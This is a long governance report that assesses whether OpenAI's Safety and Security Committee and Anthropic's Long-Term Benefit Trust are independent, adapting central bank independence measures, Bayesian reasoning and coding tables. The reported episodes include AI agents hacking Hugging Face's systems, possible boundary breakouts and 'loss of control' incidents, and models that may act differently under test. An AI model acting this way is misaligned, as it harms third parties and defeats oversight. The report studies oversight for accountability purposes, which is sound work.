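| Did the body choose its own advisers? | It chose and instructed them | The company approved or supplied them | It relied on the company's staff and lawyers |

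A dispute is weak evidence of independence when the company loses little by giving way. A committee that gets a clearer warning added to a product page has changed a decision, but executives would agree to that even if they controlled the committee. A month's delay to a major release is better evidence because executives have a strong reason to resist it.

The new questions should avoid a flaw in the 1992 rule for conflicts. A central bank that had never disagreed with its government would presumably have fallen under "all other cases" and scored 0.5, the same as a bank whose disputes had all ended in compromise. Here, if nobody outside the company knows of any disagreement, the answer is coded as a range from 0 to 1, which is also how the codebook treats an unpublished clause.

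### Why silence is hard to read

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, told Fortune in 2025 that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. "Request" understates the committee's legal power to halt a release, although Kolter may have been describing only its usual first step.

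Four different histories would look the same from outside. The committee's members may have examined each release and honestly agreed with it. They may have deferred to executives who knew more than they did. They may have objected in private and won changes that neither side announced. Or the executives may have dropped risky plans because they expected the committee to refuse. The committee is most powerful in the last case, but the only evidence of its influence might be in drafts and internal emails.

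Silence is still some evidence, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a researcher begins with even odds that a body is independent rather than captive, meaning that it does what the executives want. Suppose also that an independent body would have had a visible dispute with the company by now with probability 0.6, and a captive one with probability 0.1. The probabilities of seeing no dispute are then 0.4 and 0.9, and Bayes' rule gives

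P(independent | no dispute) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31

The absence of a public dispute has lowered the probability that the body is independent from 50 to 31 percent. But if disputes rarely become public, the chance of seeing one might be only 20 percent for an independent body and 5 percent for one that isn't independent. In that case, seeing none lowers the probability of independence only to 46 percent.

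| Probability of a visible dispute (independent, captive) | If no dispute appears | If one appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 | 31% | 86% |
| 0.2, 0.05 | 46% | 80% |
| 0.2, 0.15 | 48% | 57% |

In the first two rows, a visible dispute is much stronger evidence than silence. The third row represents minor disputes, which a captive body might have almost as often as an independent one, so observing one is only weak evidence of independence.

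A confidentiality rule that hides a dispute in one year will probably hide disputes in the next two as well, so three silent years should not be counted as three separate tests. Counting them separately, with the probabilities in the second row, would lower the probability of independence to 37 percent. The right figure is closer to 46 percent.

All these probabilities are guesses. They are useful mainly because choosing them requires a researcher to estimate how often disputes would become public before drawing conclusions from the absence of public ones. For the SSC, Kolter's answer to Fortune supports a low estimate.

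### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The clearest dispute at either company took place before the SSC existed. OpenAI's nonprofit board defied the company's staff and investors by dismissing Altman in November 2023, which a captive board would have been unlikely to do. But he returned five days later. On the four questions, the board therefore scores 1 for refusing and 0 for making its decision hold.

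The board lost because the company's employees could leave. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Observer's *Inside OpenAI's 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024) puts the number above 700 and says the signatories threatened to quit. A legal index does not cover this risk, because employees can resign regardless of the charter's terms.

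The same threat may be less serious for the SSC. Delaying one model provokes fewer people than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees who would leave with Altman might accept another month of testing. A committee that blocked several releases in a row, and so reduced the value of employees' shares, could face pressure closer to that of 2023.

The board also seems to have lacked reliable information. According to Transformer, later reporting suggested that the directors acted because Altman had allegedly misled them, in particular by making one of them believe that fellow director Tasha McCauley wanted Helen Toner off the board. Observer quotes an article in which Toner and McCauley accused Altman of having "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". Both women were on the losing side, so their account needs caution. If it is accurate, the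 board scores 0 on whether the company told it in time.

The aftermath also favoured the executives. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the investigators gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. A safety body that could appoint its own investigators could at least have offered employees confidentiality.

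Two months later Altman joined the first version of the SSC, alongside other directors and five employees. Observer reports that two of the employees, Jakub Pachocki and Aleksander Madry, had resigned over Altman's removal and come back with him, and that the other three had signed the staff letter. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, told Observer that she did not expect the other members to have "anywhere close to an equal voice" with Altman. The two resignations are better evidence of loyalty than the signatures, since nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed the letter. This history is more relevant to that first version of the committee than to the later one, which can halt releases.

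### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made a real sacrifice by slowing its own work, as one would hope a company with an effective safety body would do. It slowed down because in July its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into the systems of the software company Hugging Face.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the newest models intended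 for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It did not give a total cost, and outsiders cannot measure the delay to Astra's release without the original launch date. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release, and it released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the first pause.

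OpenAI does not mention the SSC in these three announcements or in *Safety overview* (2026), which it published with the model. The committee may have ordered, proposed or approved the pauses, or heard about them afterwards. An order from the committee is less likely for the early August pause, because OpenAI reached its conclusion one evening and announced the pause the next day. Part-time members could have met overnight, but it seems more likely that the executives acted first and then informed the committee.

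OpenAI's own procedure also seems to leave the decision to executives. Goryachev, who writes about AI governance on a personal blog, explains that the company's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that leadership then decides what to do, "with oversight from" the SSC. Oversight could mean anything from a formal vote to a briefing.

Some pauses happen too quickly for a committee to decide on them. If OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably broken out of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The SSC can influence such pauses only by setting the rules in advance, for example by deciding which alarms require a stop. A researcher would therefore need to find out who wrote the 30-minute rule and whether the SSC demanded anything stricter.

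### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was delaying its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's reason, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay is stronger evidence of restraint than the August pauses, because OpenAI gave up, at least for a time, a product it had expected to sell.

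Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, called the delay "a good decision on their part" in an interview carried by WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). Her approval carries some weight because she has no obvious reason to flatter the company. But she was judging the decision, which she described as a change of mind within OpenAI, and she did not mention the committee.

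Toner also said that developers are improvising, because there is no settled science of how to build these systems safely. Experts may therefore disagree for years about whether a safety committee should have objected to a model it approved.

OpenAI's executives had several reasons to slow down besides the SSC, and might have done so without it. The company's agents had attacked another business, which created legal risks and drew lawmakers' attention. Its published safety policy already required stronger safeguards for a model at the critical level. Its staff were also pressing for caution, and 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

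If OpenAI would have slowed down with 90 percent probability under an independent committee and 80 percent under a captive one, the slowdown raises the probability that the committee is independent from 50 percent to only 53 percent. To draw a stronger conclusion about the SSC's independence, a researcher would need evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the committee. The best evidence would be a dated committee decision that came before the executives' decision, together with the release plan the executives had proposed. Evidence that the company met a condition it disliked and asked the committee to lift would also be convincing.

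### A disputed reorganisation

The SSC depends on evidence from OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses whether models pose catastrophic risks. In 2024 the head of that team, Madry, also sat on the committee. Reorganising the team can therefore change what the committee learns, even if the committee itself stays the same.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarized the report and included a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

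The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. In both, senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ over whether a preparedness team still exists. Constantin was concerned that no single team now assesses all the risks together. This is reasonable, because a model's hacking ability and its ability to speed up AI research could together create a danger that neither group would report by itself. On OpenAI's account, the head of safety can make that combined assessment. The SSC would then receive it from one executive and depend more heavily on that person's candour.

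The reorganisation is a good test of the SSC's standing, but the result is not public. Neither account establishes whether OpenAI consulted the committee. If it did and the members agreed, the episode is unremarkable, but if they learned about the change from the newspapers, the code for telling the body in time would be 0.

### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three employees who worked on safety. A week later they wrote directly to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their dismissals had frightened their former colleagues and asked OpenAI to keep working with outside safety researchers.

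OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reasons. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI systems, when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. Korbak believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' thinking. Mikita Balesni wrote that he heard a similar explanation, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Jasmine Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. According to the letter,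 she had access to it for recruiting, had asked the company to remove that access, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces their statement. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but gave no details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

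Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has published no evidence for the wider breach and the three employees have an interest in their own version. Transformer reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed two members of an earlier safety team for "allegedly leaking information". The similar reasons for the two rounds of dismissals could mean either that the company uses leaks as a pretext or that safety staff talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do, and so break the rules more often.

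A researcher can judge the SSC's independence without knowing who was right. If the committee read the internal investigation, heard the three employees and took advice from its own lawyers, it could have shown its independence even if it decided that the dismissals were justified. If it only accepted the executives' summary, even a correct conclusion would be weak evidence of independence. OpenAI's public reply came from its research leaders, so it does not show which of these the committee did, or whether it looked into the matter at all.

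The dismissals may also make some employees more careful about reporting bad news, which the committee relies on them to do. This would be a loss even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang as saying that OpenAI's leaders claimed to "strongly agree" with the letter. Agreeing with its recommendations is easy, and a published rule on how employees may talk to outside researchers, which the letter also requested, would do more to reassure employees.

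One fear the three expressed in the letter, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, has not come true. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside organisations whose staff would assess its models from inside the company. This does not show that the SSC intervened, because Altman had promised such access on 12 September, before the dismissals.

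The assessors could still change the SSC's score on advisers. If they report to the committee, or if the committee helps choose them, its members will have technical evidence that does not depend on OpenAI's managers. If the managers choose the assessors and receive the reports first, the score is 0.5 at most. OpenAI's protocol has a section on oversight and dispute resolution, which a coder should check for any role given to the SSC.

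### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic went in the opposite direction from OpenAI's pauses by dropping a promise to stop training. Under the first versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would have stopped training any model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor reported that a board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

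On the 1992 questionnaire, a lending limit that the government could easily adjust counted as no limit. Anthropic's pause pledge turned out to be similarly adjustable. The pledge may have led executives to make cautious decisions for years, but the company removed it when competition had made it hard to keep, which is when a commitment is supposed to hold.

When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it said the board would have to approve any change after consulting the LTBT's trustees. If that rule still applied, the trustees must have given a view on ending the pledge. None of them is known to have objected in public. Consultation gave them no veto, so the board could have overruled an objection and kept it private.

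The trustees may have agreed with the decision. A careful developer that stops alone might only hand the lead to less careful ones, and a trustee devoted to the public interest could accept that argument without any pressure from the company. However, the Trust had only three trustees at the time, including the newly arrived Cuéllar, so it was in a weak position to contest a major policy. The episode makes it slightly less likely that the Trust is independent. Trustees who strongly disagreed had an unusually good reason to speak, because the decision was public and important, but there is no record of trustees airing disagreements with the company in other cases either.

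The same revision gave the trustees a new power of approval. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now assesses both the overall risk from AI and its own marginal risk, which is roughly what its models add to the risk other developers have already created. If a decision to proceed depends partly on the marginal assessment, both the board and the LTBT must approve it. Independent judgement matters most in these cases, because Anthropic would be proceeding partly on the ground that its own contribution to a danger is small.

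This approval right comes from a company policy, not from the certificate of incorporation, so a later revision could remove it, as the 2026 revision removed the pledge. The public evidence will also be lopsided, because Anthropic can publish an approval along with the model, but if the trustees signal that they would refuse, the executives may withdraw the proposal without the public hearing of it. A record of only approvals could therefore mean either that the trustees are compliant or that executives withdraw proposals they expect the trustees to refuse. The trustees could correct this by publishing the number of requests they receive, including those the company withdraws.

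Anthropic has kept to its new position since then. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down frontier development on its own. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus also warns investors that the company's public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Such a warning protects the company from lawsuits and is not evidence that anyone has ever made that sacrifice.

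### How the trustees have used their seats

A dispute between the trustees and the executives would matter most if it were over who sits on Anthropic's board. The trustees have elected a director at least once without visible conflict, when they chose Vas Narasimhan. That appointment shows that their power to elect directors works in practice, which a reader could not learn from the certificate.

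The appointment of a large drug company's chief executive as a director does not show that the trustees would choose someone the executives opposed. Many firms would like to have such a director, so the executives may have been as pleased as the trustees. A harder test would be appointing a known critic of Anthropic, or removing a director who had voted for a release that the trustees considered unsafe. No such removal has become public.

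The directors' votes would be even better evidence. If the directors the trustees elected voted differently from the rest of the board on safety questions, the Trust would be changing decisions without any trustee confronting an executive. Anthropic does not publish how its directors vote, but it could release the number of divided votes without revealing what they were about.

Replacing directors is slow, so a year without a removal is weaker evidence than the absence of a refusal by the SSC.

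### The record and the codes

The table lists who is known to have made each decision, what it cost and which facts depend on the company's word.

| Episode | Who decided | Cost to the company | Known only from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | The nonprofit's board; pressure from staff and investors reversed it | The threatened loss of most of its staff | Little, because both sides spoke publicly |
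| Pauses before Astra's release, August 2026 | OpenAI's leadership; the SSC's part is unknown | At least two weeks of training, plus extra monitoring | The size of the cost and the original schedule |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI; the SSC's part is unknown | A planned release | The test results behind the decision |
| Preparedness reorganisation, July 2026 | OpenAI's management | None known | Whether the team still works as one |
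| Three dismissals, October 2026 | OpenAI's management | Three experienced staff and public criticism | The alleged wider breach of trust |
| End of the pause pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic's board | None; it removed a possible cost | What the trustees advised |
| Narasimhan's election | The LTBT's trustees | None known | Whether the executives had wanted someone else |

The codes reflect that only the first episode shows an oversight body acting against the executives, and that this body was neither the SSC nor the LTBT.

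| Question | OpenAI's board, 2023 | SSC | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, delayed or changed a decision at a cost | 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Outcome held | 0 | No known case | No known case |
| Told in time | 0–0.5 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Chose its own advisers | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

Under the 1992 rule, the SSC and the LTBT would each have scored 0.5 for the resolution of conflicts, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of moderate independence. The full ranges are less satisfying but more accurate. With these ranges, the two bodies cannot be distinguished on this measure, and their codes should change little whether or not either company shows restraint.

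Asking people is the easiest way to narrow the ranges. Five trustees have left the LTBT, and a researcher could put the four questions to each of them, recording who answered, who refused and who cited a confidentiality agreement. Serving members could publish a yearly count of the decisions they reviewed and the number they delayed or changed, with the length of each delay and any later reversal by the company. The count could omit the models' names and the reasons, so Kolter's concern for confidentiality need not rule it out. The length of the delays is the most important figure, because a company could fill the rest of such a report with changes that required no sacrifice.

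## Combining the measures and testing whether they can be trusted

Scores of a safety body's documents, counts of its departures and records of its disputes may not agree with one another. For central banks, Cukierman and colleagues ranked countries by legal score and by turnover of governors, and found a correlation of 0.00 between the two rankings for 1950–89. Splitting the sample into industrial and developing countries made almost no difference.

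The legal measure and the turnover rate may capture different aspects of independence, in which case using both is more informative than using one. Or one of them may be mostly noise. Cukierman and colleagues thought the two captured different aspects, and they could check this because they had an outcome, inflation, to compare the measures with.

### How well legal scores predicted anything

Inflation here means the share of its value that money loses in a year, so a doubling of prices counts as a 50 percent loss. In industrial countries, a rise in the legal independence score from Norway's 0.17 to West Germany's 0.69 was associated with a yearly loss about 3 percentage points smaller. Among developing countries, where turnover was the better guide, the yearly loss was about 8 percentage points larger in a country that changed its central bank governor every two and a half years than in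 one that did so every ten years.

The result for industrial countries came from the limits on lending to the government. The items on the governor, policy formulation and objectives added nothing significant. This is discouraging for anyone scoring a safety body, because the lending limits have no counterpart in a company, and the items that can be adapted to a company failed to predict inflation. In 22 countries with all three measures, turnover and the questionnaire each helped to explain inflation, but the legal index did not.

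The item on who has the final word has a better record in research on central banks. Banaian (2008), in *Measuring Central Bank Independence*, studied countries moving from central planning to markets. Where the law gave the central bank complete authority over its own objectives, money lost an average of 17 percent of its value a year, compared with 37 percent where it did not. A single yes-or-no item on this authority explained inflation about as well as the full legal index. The sample had only 31 observations, and the lifting of price controls may explain part of the gap.

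Banaian also cites earlier work in which only banks with the strongest rule on conflicts had better inflation records. If safety bodies are similar, an intermediate code of 0.5 for who has the final word may represent much less than half the benefit of a 1.

Studies of regulators disagree about how much the law matters. Martino Maggetti (2007) examined agencies in ten Western European countries and did not find formal independence to be an important determinant of actual independence. An agency's age, its membership of European networks and the number of veto players (those whose agreement an action requires) mattered more. Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* covered seven sectors in 17 countries and found that formal independence was important, along with veto players and respect for the rule of law.

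The two studies measured practice differently. Hanretty and Koop applied two central bank measures, turnover and political vulnerability, to agency heads. These measures allow a larger sample than Maggetti's more detailed method, but they have the weaknesses already described for central banks. Hanretty and Koop also cite a 2007 study by Hayo and Voigt, which counted turnover on supreme courts, as one that traces actual independence back to formal rules.

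Legal scores can also stay the same while practice gets worse. *The case for central bank independence* (Dall'Orto Mas, Vonessen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 central banks whose economies produce 75 percent of the world's output. The banks' legal independence was largely stable in 2018 and 2019, but actual independence may have declined at almost half of them, mostly because governments pressed them to support growth. The European Central Bank published the study, and central bankers have an interest in reporting political pressure, so an outside team might have found less of it.

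### What makes a rule bind

Politicians often leave a regulator alone even when they could interfere. They may believe the regulator makes better decisions, think interference is improper, fear criticism, or want someone else to take the blame for unpopular decisions. Executives could have the same motives for leaving a safety body alone. For example, a chief executive who can tell investors that the SSC ordered a delay does not have to defend it personally.

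A weak clause may therefore do little harm in practice. Hanretty and Koop note that laws in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers over agencies, but nobody expects ministers to use those powers regularly. Anthropic's stockholders might likewise rarely use their power to amend the LTBT. But a company has fewer veto players than most governments. The seven co-founders vote their special share together, so they count as one veto player in a vote to change the Trust. Abolishing the SSC appears to need consent from both the Foundation's board and California's attorney general, while narrowing its other powers needs only the board's consent.

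The LTBT and the SSC differ in who can bring a case. Respect for the rule of law cannot explain a difference between them, since both depend on American courts.

### Tests that need no outcome data

No series like inflation exists for AI developers, but researchers can still check whether coders agree. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop surveyed 175 agencies about their own statutes, then read the statutes of 20 of them to check the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.79. The formula is

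alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so the two sets of answers had 21 percent of the disagreement that chance would produce. With only two safety bodies, the figure would be unstable. Two coders who score 11 items for each body produce 22 pairs of codes. If chance would make them disagree on 60 percent of pairs, four disagreements give an alpha of 0.70 and five give 0.62. The list of disputed clauses is more useful than the figure.

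Hanretty and Koop also tested whether each item belonged in the index. Rules on who appoints an agency's board and chief executive, and exclusive authority over a sector, were either unrelated or negatively related to the rest of the agency's formal independence. They argue that indices treat an agency's powers as part of its independence, although an agency with few powers may use them without any interference.

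Their objection applies to the codebook's item on decisions, which gives more credit for wider powers. The item is still worth keeping, because a company can ignore an independent body that decides nothing. But readers should be able to see the result without it, so the table below recalculates the two averages under several sets of weights.

| Weighting | LTBT, 2026 charter | SSC |
|---|---|---|
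| All 11 items equal | 0.18–0.64 | 0.32–0.64 |
| Appointment and decisions left out | 0.17–0.61 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Removal, final word and override routes count double | 0.18–0.68 | 0.32–0.61 |
| Equal weight for members, powers, resources, and amendment and enforcement | 0.19–0.61 | 0.35–0.65 |

The ranges overlap in every row. The two bodies are known to differ on only one item, the mandate, so no reasonable choice of weights can show which is more legally independent until more documents are public.

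The codebook should also put clear cases in the right order. It passes one easy test, because the advisory committee that Altman sat on in May 2024 scores 0 on decisions and on the final word, below the committee that replaced it. Google's short-lived council and Axon's ethics board make poor tests, since their failures shaped the items. A fairer test would use bodies from other fields, such as the committees that monitor drug trials or the trusts that own newspapers. Experts would first rank these bodies, and coders who had not seen the ranking would then score them.

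Researchers can also register predictions before the next dispute. Each prediction needs a probability, a deadline and a named source that will settle it. Useful subjects include:

- whether the LTBT fills its fifth seat by the middle of 2027
- whether OpenAI changes the SSC's contract before it sells shares to the public
- whether anyone who leaves either body joins the company within a year
- whether a halt ordered by the SSC lasts until the committee lifts it

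The last of these would be the most informative. Suppose a halt would last with probability 0.9 if the committee is independent and 0.4 if it is captive. If a researcher starts from even odds, a halt that lasts raises the probability of independence to 69 percent, and one that the company reverses lowers it to 14 percent. Writing the probabilities down beforehand stops the researcher from deciding afterwards that they had expected whichever result occurred. Disputes are rare, so predictions about vacancies and documents would provide more frequent, though weaker, tests.

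### A profile instead of one number

Cukierman and colleagues could combine legal independence and turnover into one index because they had an outcome, inflation, on which to base the formula. Without an outcome, any formula for combining legal clauses with resignations would be arbitrary. Banaian objects even to adding up legal items, because two banks that each have six of eight features then count as equally independent, whichever six they have. He prefers to sort banks into categories.

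A profile keeps the measures apart and shows how uncertain each one is.

| Measure | LTBT | SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 0.18–0.64 | 0.32–0.64 |
| Lowest of removal, final word and override | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 |
| Exits per seat-year, with 95 percent interval | 0.46 (0.15–1.08) | Unknown; 0.00 (0.00–0.43) if nobody has left |
| Most important known tie | A trustee left for a senior job at Anthropic | A member runs a company that is a major OpenAI customer |
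| Known disputes with executives | None | None |

An entry of "none" for disputes should be read with caution, because a confidential body may not disclose its disputes. The profile should also include a date and state its most important assumption, which for the SSC is that the Foundation's board counts as independent.

Once the ranges are narrow enough, a researcher can place a body in one of four groups.

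| Law | Conduct | What to investigate next |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Independent | Whether any dispute was costly enough to be a real test, and whether the company influences who joins |
| Strong | Dependent | Late or missing information, members' ties, and customs that override the documents |
| Weak | Independent | Whether the executives simply agree with the body, and what would change under a new chief executive |
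| Weak | Dependent | Whether anyone else, such as a regulator or the full board, can stop the company |

The 1992 data on central banks include a rough example of each. West Germany had the highest legal score and changed its governor about once a decade. Argentina's legal score was above the median, but its governors lasted about 13 months. Poland had the lowest legal score and changed its governor every two years in the 1980s.

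Japan's central bank had a legal score of only 0.18, yet the country's inflation was among the lowest in the sample. Cukierman and colleagues point out that the finance ministry had strong influence over the bank but was unusually opposed to inflation, so the bank may never have needed to resist it. A safety body with weak legal powers could look equally successful under cautious executives, but its record would be weak evidence of how it would fare under less cautious ones.

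Low turnover does not confirm that a strong charter works. In the 1992 data on central banks, legal independence scores predicted inflation no better in developing countries where governors stayed longer than in those where they left sooner.

### How the scores can mislead

Once a score matters to a company's reputation, the company has a reason to adopt clauses that raise it with little sacrifice. A company whose safety body is coded 0.5 on every item could write a stronger mandate, lengthen members' terms and give the body control of its own budget. If these changes raised all three codes to 1, the average would rise from 0.50 to 0.64, but the lowest code would remain 0.5 and stockholders could still abolish the body as easily as before.

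Even honest reforms can make an index less useful. Banaian reports that every country in Europe's monetary union came to score eight out of eight for political independence on the index of Grilli and colleagues, so the index could no longer distinguish between them. When a company adds a clause to its charter, coders could ask whether the clause would have changed the outcome of an earlier dispute. For example, a longer term of office would not have helped OpenAI's board in November 2023, because the threat came from staff who were ready to leave.

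Scores also mislead when they rely on what companies report about themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit whose AI Safety Index grades developers, asked companies in a survey whether they had commissioned outside tests before releasing a model. OpenAI answered yes for its o3 model and named testers including METR. The answer is useful but doesn't show how free the testers were. When METR (2026) evaluated a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication.

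An index of this kind covers many subjects and compares several companies, so it suits readers who want a quick overall picture. A single grade for governance is much less useful for judging a safety body, since readers cannot tell from it whether a company lost marks because its founders can overrule the body or because the company answered fewer questions. Survey answers could be a starting point if scorers checked them against documents. Hanretty and Koop left the word "independence" out of their survey so that agencies would be less tempted to give flattering answers.

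One extreme case can distort the overall result. In the 1992 data, Iceland had the lowest turnover of any industrial country and the highest inflation. When Iceland was removed, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in inflation, up from 34 percent. Researchers can check a safety body in the same way by recalculating its profile without each episode in turn. Without Cuéllar's move to Anthropic, the LTBT's rate of irregular exits falls from 0.28 to 0.19, and its most important known tie disappears.

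OpenAI now faces this problem too. California sued the company in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If true, the claim is serious evidence about OpenAI's safety, but it should affect the SSC's profile only if evidence emerges of what the committee knew about the incidents and what it did.

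### The documents that would help most

The width of a legal range is the sum of the gaps in its items, so a researcher can calculate how much each document could narrow the range.

| Body | Document | Items it could settle | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTBT | Trust agreement | Appointment, term, removal | 40% |
| LTBT | Certificate of incorporation | Decisions, final word, override routes | 30% |
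| LTBT | Agreement on information and resources | Access, budget | 20% |
| LTBT | Conflict-of-interest policy | Ties | 10% |
| SSC | Written consent of September 2024 and Foundation bylaws | Appointment, term, removal, budget | 57% |
| SSC | Contract with OpenAI Group | Decisions | 14% |
| SSC | Support agreement | Access | 14% |
| SSC | Conflict-of-interest policy | Ties | 14% |

Securities filings should include Anthropic's certificate and probably the SSC's contract, but not the consent and bylaws that would narrow the SSC's range most. OpenAI could more easily improve the behavioural evidence by publishing the dates when the SSC's members joined and left.

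California's lawsuit could uncover material that no securities filing covers. Courts can order companies to hand over internal papers such as minutes and emails, and some of these become public if they are used as evidence, though a settlement could end the case first. A state law requiring safety audits would help only if the auditors had to examine the safety body's own records.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is less likely to produce such records. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could keep either promise without disclosing anything about how its safety body reaches decisions.

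### What embedded assessors can see

Both companies now let outside assessors work inside them. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that examining only the finished model misses some of the worst risks. A model can cause harm while the company is using it internally before release, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. The SSC's clearest power is over releases, so assessors who watch training could find problems that arise before the committee's review.

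The terms differ greatly, even for the same assessor.

| Assessor and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | The model through an interface, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with office space, company laptops and internal tools | No approval needed; redactions only in narrow categories |
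| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, with pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six weeks, mainly on tests of model alignment | No public results on models used only inside the company |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the assessor more freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture among the permitted redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may publicly describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether the removal was justified. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks for Anthropic, lacks these rights and needs the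 company's permission to publish.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, an executive at the security firm Suzu Labs, said the comparison weakens the company's case. Large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, and in his view six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also answer to a public authority, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

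OpenAI's programme has drawn stronger criticism because Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

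Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of Apollo's terms, the team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers can at least learn that information is missing.

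Assessors can also depend on the company they evaluate. Anthropic's criteria require that assessors hold no equity in that company. Goodfire, the fourth assessor at OpenAI, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The codebook's questions about appointment, ties, access and the final word therefore apply to assessors too, with the last becoming whether the company can override an assessor's decisions about publication.

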